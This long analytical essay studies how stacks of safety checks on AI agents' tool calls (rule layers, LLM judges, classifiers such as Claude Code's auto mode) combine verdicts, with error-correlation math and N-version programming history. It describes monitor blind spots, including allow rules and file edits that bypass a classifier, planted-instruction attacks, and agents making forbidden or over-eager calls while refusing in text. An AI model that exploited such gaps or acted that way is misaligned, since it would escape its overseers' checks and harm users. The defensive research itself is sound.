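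Recognising harmful actions takes more than comparing them with past cases. Yang tried giving each new action the verdict of the most similar earlier one. On 98 semantic cases this was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict, because the closest match to a theft was often a nearly identical but harmless action. A judge that assessed each action on its own was right 70% of the time, and 84% when it could also consult earlier cases on which two judges had agreed.

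### From harmful text to harmful actions

Many ready-made detectors were trained on conversations. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 3, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe according to a list of harmful content. Ray tried it as a check on agents. On a hand-picked set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. On material from AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the attackers' goals and 10% of the users' own tasks.

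The 60 hand-picked cases were tool calls, while the AgentDojo items were plain sentences without any history, so difficulty with tool calls does not explain the detector's misses. The kind of violation changed, and Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful content carries over only partly to breaches of an agent's policy. A sentence asking for a payment contains nothing harmful in itself, and is an attack only if a stranger planted it. Some of the misses may therefore reflect missing information more than poor judgement. The sample is also small enough, at 35 attackers' goals, that 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 70%.

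The same items were also difficult for the LLM judges that Ray ran. Across all 23 detectors, AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better.

A detector trained on harmful text will probably have trouble recognising harmful actions. In harmful text, the harm is usually in the words, as in instructions for making a poison. A harmful action may consist of an amount and an account number, and it is harmful because of what the call does and because the agent lacks permission to make it. A detector learns little about either from examples of harmful text.

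*ToolSafe* (2026), the paper that introduced TS-Guard, reports that most of the detectors it compares do well at catching harmful tool calls when a malicious user asks for them, but much worse when a planted instruction causes them. Many also flag harmless calls simply because the history contains a planted instruction.

Training on tool calls reduces this confusion but doesn't eliminate it. The error analysis in *StepGuard* (2026) finds that the model can give too much weight to sensitive tool names or a suspicious context, and too little to whether the user authorised the action and what it does. In 79 of the errors, the context was suspicious but the agent had dealt with it safely.

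Ray also cites *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which found that safe behaviour in text does not carry over reliably to tool calls. The study tested six models as agents in 17,420 runs. Even with added safety instructions, in 219 runs the agent made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final answer. When the instructions encouraged tool use, this happened in 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals. Similarly, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) reports that two models that broke no rules in text-only tests broke them in up to 85% of cases once they had tools.

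Both studies are about agents, not detectors, so they support Ray's point only by analogy. A model that makes a forbidden call might still recognise the same call as forbidden when asked to judge it. Some of the agents Cartagena and Teixeira tested may have looked up the data and refused only after seeing what it was.

A detector designed to check actions can also perform poorly in a new setting. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, tested DeAction, an existing detector for such agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its underlying model, DeAction judged 35.2% of the explicitly unsafe actions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the same model with ordinary judging instructions. On standard computer tasks, DeAction did better than the model with ordinary instructions.

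### What remains of the premise

The premise holds up best for capable general-purpose models. If the danger is visible in their input, they can recognise many harmful actions that the rule-writer left out, in wording that no rule anticipated. The same cannot be assumed of all learned detectors. A small classifier can answer in a fraction of a second, but its score on a familiar benchmark is a poor guide to how it will perform on another organisation's tool calls. That organisation would have to test the classifier on its own tool calls, in the format its agents use, with whole sources of data kept out of training.

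It is still mostly unproven that a learned detector can recognise kinds of danger that nobody has seen before. A detector that catches some dangers the rules miss may also miss some of the same ones they do, so its miss rate alone does not determine how much protection the two give together.

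## How separate verdicts become one decision

The fourth premise is that a stack can combine its detectors' verdicts while keeping the strengths of each. A rule layer may block a command that a judge would allow, or allow one that the judge would block, so the stack needs a fixed way to settle such disagreements.

Under the *any-block rule*, the stack stops an action if any detector would block it, and under the *all-block rule*, only if every detector would. With *fixed precedence*, the checks run in a set order until one matches the action, and that check decides. With *escalation*, the stack passes some actions to a person, such as those the detectors disagree on.

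In this invented example, a rule layer and a judge check the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions. There are 50 harmful actions that both miss and five harmless ones that both would stop.

| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 300 | 20 |
| Judge alone | 100 | 30 |
| Any-block rule | 50 | 45 |
| All-block rule | 350 | 5 |

### Limits that hold for any two detectors

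The overlaps of 50 and five are arbitrary, but some limits hold whatever the overlap is. Let m_A and m_B be the miss rates of two detectors, and f_A and f_B their false-alarm rates. An any-block stack misses a harmful action only if both detectors miss it, and the actions that both miss cannot outnumber the actions that either one misses. The stack raises a false alarm whenever either detector does. So

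m_any ≤ min(m_A, m_B)

max(f_A, f_B) ≤ f_any ≤ f_A + f_B

Under the all-block rule, the two kinds of error change places:

max(m_A, m_B) ≤ m_all ≤ m_A + m_B

f_all ≤ min(f_A, f_B)

None of this assumes that the errors are independent. (Multiplying the two miss rates to get m_any does assume it.) The two rules are also linked by an identity:

m_any + m_all = m_A + m_B

In the table, the any-block rule has 50 misses and the all-block rule has 350, which together equal the two detectors' separate totals of 300 and 100. The sums always match, so if each detector's total stays fixed, less overlap between their misses lowers the any-block rule's count and raises the all-block rule's count by the same amount. The two rules' false alarms also add up to the detectors' separate totals.

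Neither rule can reduce both kinds of error at once, because the any-block rule never raises fewer false alarms than either detector alone, and the all-block rule never misses fewer harmful actions. One way to reduce both is to add a third detector and take a majority vote. If three detectors each misjudge 10% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers both error rates to 2.8%. Another way is to retune the detectors, for instance by making each one in an all-block stack block more readily than it would alone.

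A third possibility is to ask a person. Suppose the stack blocks an action when both detectors would, allows it when both would, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Let p be the share of harmful disputed actions that the reviewer lets through, and q the share of harmless ones that the reviewer stops. Then

m = m_any + p(m_all − m_any)

f = f_all + q(f_any − f_all)

With a perfect reviewer (p = q = 0), the stack would miss as few harmful actions as the any-block rule (50 in the table) and raise as few false alarms as the all-block rule (five). But in a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With a reviewer who stopped the same share, the stack in the table would miss about 309 harmful actions, slightly more than the rules alone.

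Human reviewers might do better if they saw only the disputed actions. But if one action in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers of this stack would still see about 130 harmless actions for every harmful one.

### When the order of the checks matters

Systems with more than two verdicts often extend the any-block rule by ranking verdicts by strictness and following the strictest. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents that does this within a single policy. The engine denies an action if any matching rule denies it, allows it if at least one rule allows it and none denies it, and uses a default if no rule matches. Two policies can also be joined so that an action runs only if both allow it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a later approval cannot release an action that the agent had no authority to take.

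When a stack follows the strictest verdict, the order of the checks doesn't affect the decision, and adding a check never lets more actions through. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) proves both points for checks that judge an action without changing it. Besanson also notes that a stack can't detect a kind of harm that none of its checks detects.

A stack that adds up scores may lose these guarantees. Suppose each check gives an action 1 point if it allows it and 0 if it blocks it, the stack multiplies each score by a weight, and the action runs if the total reaches a threshold τ. Besanson derives the exact condition under which the other checks can outvote a block. With W for the sum of the weights and w_min for the smallest weight, it amounts to

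τ ≤ W − w_min

If three checks each have weight 1, a threshold of 2.5 lets any one of them block an action, because the other two approvals add up to only 2. With a threshold of 2, any two approvals are enough to allow the action, even if the third check rejects it.

Problems also arise when a check corrects an action instead of just judging it. In Besanson's example, an agent orders stock using a faulty unit price, and one check replaces the price with a reliable one. This changes the value of the order, but the check that enforces the spending limit may already have approved the old value. Besanson's remedy is to rerun every check on the corrected order. If a second check can also change the order, by cutting the quantity to fit the budget, the result may depend on which correction comes first, as it did in 86 of the 243 cases Besanson tried.

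With fixed precedence, the effect depends on what the first check is able to do. If it can only block, and otherwise passes the action on, the stack follows the any-block rule. If it can only allow, the stack follows the all-block rule, since it stops an action only when the first check fails to allow it and a later one blocks it. An allow rule at the front therefore puts a floor under the miss rate. If allow rules let through a share c of harmful actions, and the later checks miss a share m′ of the rest, then

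m = c + (1 − c)m′

Even if the later checks were perfect, the stack would still miss the share c.

### Two looks at the same action

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these methods. In August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team subscribers, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan.

As Anthropic described the system in March 2026, an action passes through up to three tiers. The first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, along with anything the user's allow rules permit. The second allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier built on a language model.

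The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before answering. Actions that the filter lets through never reach the second stage. Auto mode therefore blocks an action only if both stages would, which is the all-block rule. As the limits above require, the two stages together wrongly block no more actions than either would alone, and they miss at least as many that should be blocked.

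| | Harmless actions stopped (10,000 real tool calls) | Over-eager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reversed about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also reversed about 11% of the filter's correct flags on over-eager actions and 4% of its correct flags on leaks. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

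Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare harm is. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the miss rates are those for over-eager actions, then out of 100,000 actions the filter alone would stop 93 of the 100 harmful ones and about 8,500 harmless ones, a precision of about 1%. The two stages together would stop 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, a precision of about 17%. Adding the reasoning stage would let ten more harmful actions through and prevent about 8,100 unnecessary interruptions.

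That is probably worth it for routine programming, since people will switch off a tool that stops one harmless action in twelve. It may not be worth it for work on a live database. Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it may treat "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the branch's history, which the user did not ask for. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

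When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is present. This form of escalation also depends on a low false-alarm rate. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

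A classifier may also fail to return a verdict. Claude Code then blocks the action, according to Anthropic's documentation. Yang's AgentTrust returns "review" when it cannot reach its judge. If either system let the action run instead, an outage would have the same effect as an allow rule that matched every action.

### What an allow rule removes

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve each command, and many users wrote allow rules to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, Anthropic reports, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Some 5% allowed any shell command at all. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which comes to much the same thing, because a Python program can run shell commands. (Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users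 or only of those with a rule. Depending on the answer, between a quarter and a half of users had a rule this broad.)

If these rules stayed in force, they would allow most shell commands before the classifier could check them, and c in the formula would be close to 1 for such commands. Auto mode therefore ignores these rules, which apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Narrow allow rules, such as one for a project's test command, stay in force, so the commands they match skip the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, a narrow rule can let a destructive command through if the command has an option that the rule's author didn't anticipate. Users can choose a setting that suspends all their allow rules for shell commands, but they then have to wait for the classifier each time.

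The second tier, which lets the agent edit project files, is also an allow rule. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the harmless ones. Agents often achieved the same effect as a risky command by editing files, and the classifier never checked those edits.

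With m = 0.81 and m′ = 0.703, the formula gives c ≈ 0.36, so about 36% of the actions that needed stopping bypassed the classifier. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have left a miss rate of about 36% on these tasks. Ambiguous tasks are unusually hard, though, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Block rules that run first have the opposite effect. In Claude Code, "deny" rules run before the classifier and nothing later can reverse them, while "ask" rules always prompt the user. The classifier then applies its own order of precedence to rules that Anthropic and its customers write in plain English. "Hard" denials always apply. Listed exceptions can override "soft" denials, and so can a user who asks for the specific action, for example with "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

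A developer can add an exception that cancels a soft denial set by the developer's company. The classifier ignores exceptions stored in the project's own files, because otherwise a downloaded project could come with its own permissions. Since the classifier is a language model, even a hard denial can fail if the model misinterprets it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells companies to use an ordinary deny rule.

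### Vetoes that a model cannot overturn

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes a general principle: "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." Wahi's system does not check tool calls. It repeatedly rewrites the prompts of AI systems that do work such as contract review. Fixed checks examine each proposed change first, for example by limiting the number of edits, and an LLM then grades it. If M = 1 when a change passes the fixed checks and T = 1 when the LLM approves, the change takes effect only if

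M ∧ T = 1

The LLM can reject a change that passed the fixed checks, but it cannot overturn their rejections, so this is the any-block rule.

Auto mode is more similar to this than it looks. Its reasoning stage can overturn only blocks from the fast filter, which is also a learned detector and which Anthropic tuned to block too much, so a deny rule still blocks an action even if a model approves it.

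Wahi's system also tests each change after applying it and undoes the change if the results get worse. In about 50 rounds, the fixed checks and these tests led to 13 rejections or reversals. Six of those changes had passed both the fixed checks and the LLM but made the results worse. One of them cut the share of test cases passed from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system could undo these changes because they were only edits to a prompt, but an agent's harmful actions can rarely be undone.

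If nothing can overturn a rule's veto, the rule's mistakes are final too. Two of the 13 rejected changes had followed the instructions given to the LLM that drafted them. Those instructions allowed up to three new examples at a time, but a fixed check rejected any change with more than one.

### What the any-block rule buys

Under the any-block rule, adding a detector can't cause new misses on the actions it checks, though the new detector may not catch anything the others missed.

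*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack of fixed and LLM checks for systems in which several agents work together. The possible verdicts are allow, reflect (send the agent feedback but let it continue), confirm (ask the user) and block, and the stack follows the strictest one returned. The fixed checks cover which agents may contact each other, the format of their messages and the abilities each agent may use. One set of LLM checks looks for planted instructions and unauthorised tool calls inside each agent. Another set compares messages with the role the developer gave each agent. Kachuee and colleagues tested the stack on six benchmarks with different parts switched on and off, using GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent.

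| Checks in force | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed checks | 26.4% |
| LLM checks on roles | 21.7% |
| LLM checks inside agents | 7.8% |
| Both sets of LLM checks | 5.1% |
| Everything | 4.8% |

Adding the fixed checks never changed the rate by more than 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. This is probably because most of these attacks used permitted routes and ordinary message formats. A different set of fixed rules, such as limits on what each tool may do, might have done better.

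The attack rate was 22.0% with both fixed checks and role checks, slightly higher than with role checks alone. The difference may well be due to chance. Even a real increase would not contradict Besanson's proof, because the proof concerns a single action, and an agent whose action is stopped goes on to propose another. Agents guarded by the complete stack completed harmless tasks about as well as unguarded agents did, though Kachuee and colleagues do not report how each part affected this.

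GLiGuard, a small text classifier that judges prompts and answers rather than actions, applies the any-block rule to its own predictions. For each prompt, it predicts whether the text is safe, what category of harm it falls under, and what kind of jailbreak it uses (an attempt to get a model to abandon its safety rules). In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining these predictions. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses more cases or raises more false alarms.

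| Flag a prompt if any of these does | SimpleSafetyTests | OpenAI Moderation | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.4 | 73.0 | 87.0 |
| Safety, harm category | 97.7 | 69.0 | 87.7 |
| Safety, jailbreak | 95.6 | 70.3 | 87.2 |
| All three | 98.7 | 66.9 | 87.3 |

The combination helped on SimpleSafetyTests, where the prompts are plainly harmful and an extra flag is almost always right. It hurt on the OpenAI set because many prompts there are ambiguous, and the extra flags produce more false alarms. Zaratiana and colleagues adopted the safety and harm-category version because it had the best average. However, they chose it using the same benchmarks on which they report its performance, and a lead of 0.7 points could easily disappear on other data.

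GLiGuard also has an override in the other direction for a model's answers. If it predicts that an answer is a refusal, it marks the answer as safe regardless of its other predictions. Like an allow rule, this lets one wrong prediction cancel several correct ones.

### Rules and a judge on the same actions

Yang's first AgentTrust paper tested the combination the fourth premise is about. If the rules return "block", the stack blocks the action. Otherwise it sends the action to a judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3, and follows the stricter of the two verdicts. The table gives the results on the 630 cases for which Yang had patched the rules, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

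| | Dangerous actions missed (of 344) | Harmless actions flagged (of 188) | Correct verdicts (of 630) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22 (6.4%) | 4 (2.1%) | 95.4% |
| Judge | 6 (1.7%) | 6 (3.2%) | 85.1% |
| Rules and judge | 1 (0.3%) | 9 (4.8%) | 90.5% |

Both error rates are within the limits for the any-block rule, which allow at most six misses and ten false alarms. The large drop in misses, from 22 to one, is the best evidence so far for the premise, but it came with five more false alarms and a lower share of correct verdicts.

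Yang attributes the lower accuracy to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones in the benchmark, so that false alarms weigh more than misses. That cannot be right for these cases, because 188 are safe and 344 are dangerous. The combined system gave about 60 wrong verdicts, and only ten were misses or false alarms. The other 50 or so must be mostly actions that deserved a warning and got a stricter verdict, or dangerous actions that the system sent to review instead of blocking.

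The 4.8% false-alarm rate covers only the 188 harmless actions. It excludes actions that should run with a warning but don't run, so it probably understates how often the combined system causes unnecessary interruptions. Yang found that the judge tends to be too strict with routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, when it has no information about the project.

If one action in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, adding the judge would catch about six more harmful actions per 100,000 actions checked and flag about 2,700 more harmless ones, some only with a warning. The judge also takes about 1.6 seconds for each action the rules don't block, while the rules take about two milliseconds. Yang recommends using both where missing a harmful action would be very damaging, and the rules alone for interactive programming.

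Yang also tried a version that makes fewer calls to the judge, consulting it only when the rules return "warn" or "review". On the first benchmark of 300 cases, consulting the judge on everything the rules didn't block had cut misses from seven to one and raised false alarms from three to twelve. In a pilot on the same benchmark, the restricted version kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added only about 30% as many false alarms. These percentages come from small counts, about five of the six avoided misses and about three of the nine added false alarms.

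The pilot could do this well only because the rules, which Yang had developed on the same 300 cases, had already matched most of the dangerous actions they failed to stop. In this version, the judge examines only actions that match a rule. On unfamiliar actions, the rules missed about half the dangerous ones, and the judge could help only with those that had triggered a warning.

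## What it means for errors to be independent

In Yang's test of rules and a judge on 344 dangerous actions, the rules missed 22, the judge missed six, and one action got past both. If the misses were independent, we would expect about 0.4 actions to get past both (22 × 6 / 344). One action is too few to show whether the two detectors fail independently.

The third premise concerns harmful actions only. The errors of detectors A and B are independent if

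P(B misses | A misses) = P(B misses)

If detectors A and B make independent errors, B misses the same share of the harmful actions that A misses as it does of harmful actions in general. Independent detectors still miss some of the same actions by chance. If they never missed the same action, their errors would be dependent, but in a helpful way.

### Multiplying miss rates

If the checks' errors are independent, the chance that they all miss is the product of their separate miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. But if they all fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, ten times the risk of relying on the single technique.

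Real detectors usually fall somewhere in between. For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ is the error correlation. To compute φ, write a 1 for each harmful action that one detector misses and a 0 for each one it catches, do the same for the other detector, and take the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two lists. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to defences for chatbots and point out that multiplication is the special case φ = 0. The formula is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of φ. It does require both detectors to examine the same inputs, so it may not describe a stack in which one check alters an action before the next examines it.

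For two detectors that each miss 10% of harmful actions, the formula gives:

| φ | Both miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second detector whose errors are correlated with the first's still helps, but less than an independent one would. At φ = 0.4, it catches more than half of what the first one misses, but the combined miss rate is 4.6 times what you get by multiplying the two detectors' miss rates.

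Small correlations between detectors' misses matter more as the detectors improve. If two detectors each miss 1% of cases independently, both miss the same case 0.01% of the time. If their misses are correlated at φ = 0.1, that rises to 0.11%, eleven times as much. When each detector misses 10%, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate only from 1% to 1.9%.

φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one detector misses 10% of harmful actions and the other 30%, the first must catch at least two thirds of what the second misses, so the two lists can't match. With p₁ as the smaller rate, the ceiling is

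φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

which is 0.51 for these two rates. In the invented stack of the previous section, the rules missed 30%, the judge missed 10% and both missed 5%. That makes φ about 0.15, which looks negligible, but it is 29% of the ceiling, and the joint miss rate is 5% instead of 3%. Yang therefore reports φ as a share of its ceiling as well.

### What people mistake for independence

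Multiplication requires unrelated misses on harmful actions. Developers who rely on it often have evidence of something else.

People who combine detectors may know only that the detectors have different designs. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, researchers who combine defences justify doing so by how different the mechanisms look, without measuring whether they fail on different inputs. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks have little in common in design but all depend on one power supply, so a single power cut disables them all.

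Checkers built by different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. Cisco and NVIDIA built the two skill scanners that Sanko and Tian tested, but both scanners can use the same language model. If they do, they are likely to share some of its mistakes.

Two detectors can also flag mostly different actions and still miss the same harmful ones. For example, they might each stop 18 of 20 harmful actions and 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. If they stop the same 18 harmful actions but entirely different harmless ones, they both stop only 18 of the 218 actions that at least one of them stops, or 8%. Yet they miss the same two harmful actions, so φ = 1 and the second detector adds only false alarms.

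The direct way to check for independence is to run both detectors on the same labelled harmful actions and count the ones that both miss. This takes many actions. If two detectors each miss 10 of 100, the expected number of joint misses is one if their errors are independent and about three if φ = 0.2, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

Two detectors that never influence each other can still miss the same actions, because some actions are hard for detectors in general. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which programmers independently write N programs to one specification and the system follows the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that the programs would also fail independently, as engineers commonly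 assume of hardware parts that wear out.

Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x, and choose two of them at random. On this one input, both programs fail with probability θ(x)², because neither programmer influences the other. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two average failure rates gives (E[θ])². The probability that both checks fail exceeds this by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that errors are independent, since difficulty can vary a great deal around a low average.

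Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 90% of harmful actions are easy, so that a detector misses 1% of them, and the other 10% are so hard that it misses 91% of them. Its overall miss rate is 10%. Together, two such detectors miss

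0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%

of harmful actions, not 1%. Here φ = 0.81, even though the detectors may share no code, training data or maker.

Adding more detectors of this kind hardly helps. Ten of them together would still miss 3.9% of harmful actions, compared with one in ten billion if their errors were independent. Majority voting helps even less. With three of these detectors, it cuts the miss rate from 10% to only 9.8%, rather than the 2.8% expected with independent errors, because most of the detectors are usually wrong about a hard action.

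Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried invented distributions. In one, the average program fails on one input in 5,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With this distribution, achieving that would take 17 programs.

Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most one in ten billion, a developer would need to run about 30 billion harmful test cases with no joint misses.

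The variance formula describes the average over randomly chosen pairs, but two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee note. Testing several detectors on representative cases may therefore reveal a pair that does much better than average.

### Detectors with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population, so an input has the same difficulty for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, and showed that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the difficulties of an input for the two methods, then

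P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if their errors were independent.

Suppose half of all harmful actions have a known signature and the other half look like ordinary work:

| | Known signature | Looks like ordinary work | All harmful actions |
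|---|---|---|---|
| Rules miss | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Judge misses | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Both miss | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

If the errors were independent, the joint miss rate would be 1%, about five times as high. If the judge had the same weaknesses as the rules, the joint rate would be 1.8%.

This is the strongest form of the argument for combining rules with learned detectors. It holds even if neither detector is especially good, and it is a reason to prefer a rule layer to a second judge with the same miss rate.

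Rules and learned classifiers may have opposite weaknesses. A rule layer misses an action when no pattern fits it. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode came from misjudging the user's consent, which a rule that blocks the command would ignore. But some actions are hard for both, such as a command that is harmful only because of facts that neither detector receives, and these raise the covariance of their errors. Yang measured a median φ of 0.01 between rules and judges, compared with 0.43 between pairs of judges, so the errors of the mixed pairs were close to independent but not clearly negatively correlated.

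Developers may also lose this advantage over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen if a company responds to every incident by adding a rule and changing the judge's instructions. Both detectors would then handle past incidents well, but they would share a larger proportion of their remaining misses.

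### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, a task taken from a simple missile-defence system.

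Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of these. If failures were independent, then given the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on about 126 inputs. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the difference.

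A Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of those and on 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Their φ is about 0.59, the highest value possible with these failure rates. But of the 90 pairs with one program from each university in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed on the same input.

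About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, as the difficulty model would suggest.

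Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it fails. They limited that conclusion to this one problem. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience.

### The objections and the reply

Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after first presenting their results.

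The critics said their own experiment at UCLA had come out differently. Among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults that seemed unrelated had often made programs fail on the same input. This reply is convincing, and it applies to detectors too. A rule may miss an action because its pattern is too narrow, and a judge may miss the same action because it misreads the user's request, so the action runs even though the two errors have different causes.

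The critics also called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson pointed to the low failure rate of 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The students had done their own testing in addition to the 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson that found extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures. They agreed that their process would not be good enough for life-critical software. Neither side had data showing whether a stricter process would have made joint failures rarer.

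There was also a dispute about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. One critic argued that only matching wrong answers should count, because otherwise no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it needs to. The critic's objection does not apply to detectors in an any-block stack, because a harmful action runs if every detector lets it through.

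The best support for the original finding is a replication led by Eckhardt, which tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The programmers used a method close to UCLA's, and Eckhardt's group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

Redundancy still helped. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 600 times less often than a single program.

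The question is practical again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program.

### What antivirus engines show

Antivirus engines are closer to action detectors, since they also decide whether something is harmful, and a stack of them can block it if any engine flags it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, used malicious programs that decoy computers had collected in 2008. They submitted each program to 32 engines daily for up to 30 days, and left out the six engines that missed more than 10%. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the study with samples from August 2012. Both studies tested only the part of each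 engine that matches files against known signatures.

| | Bishop and colleagues | Cukier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines kept | 26 of 32 | 35 of 42 |
| Single engines that caught everything | None | None |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | Under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | Under 24% |
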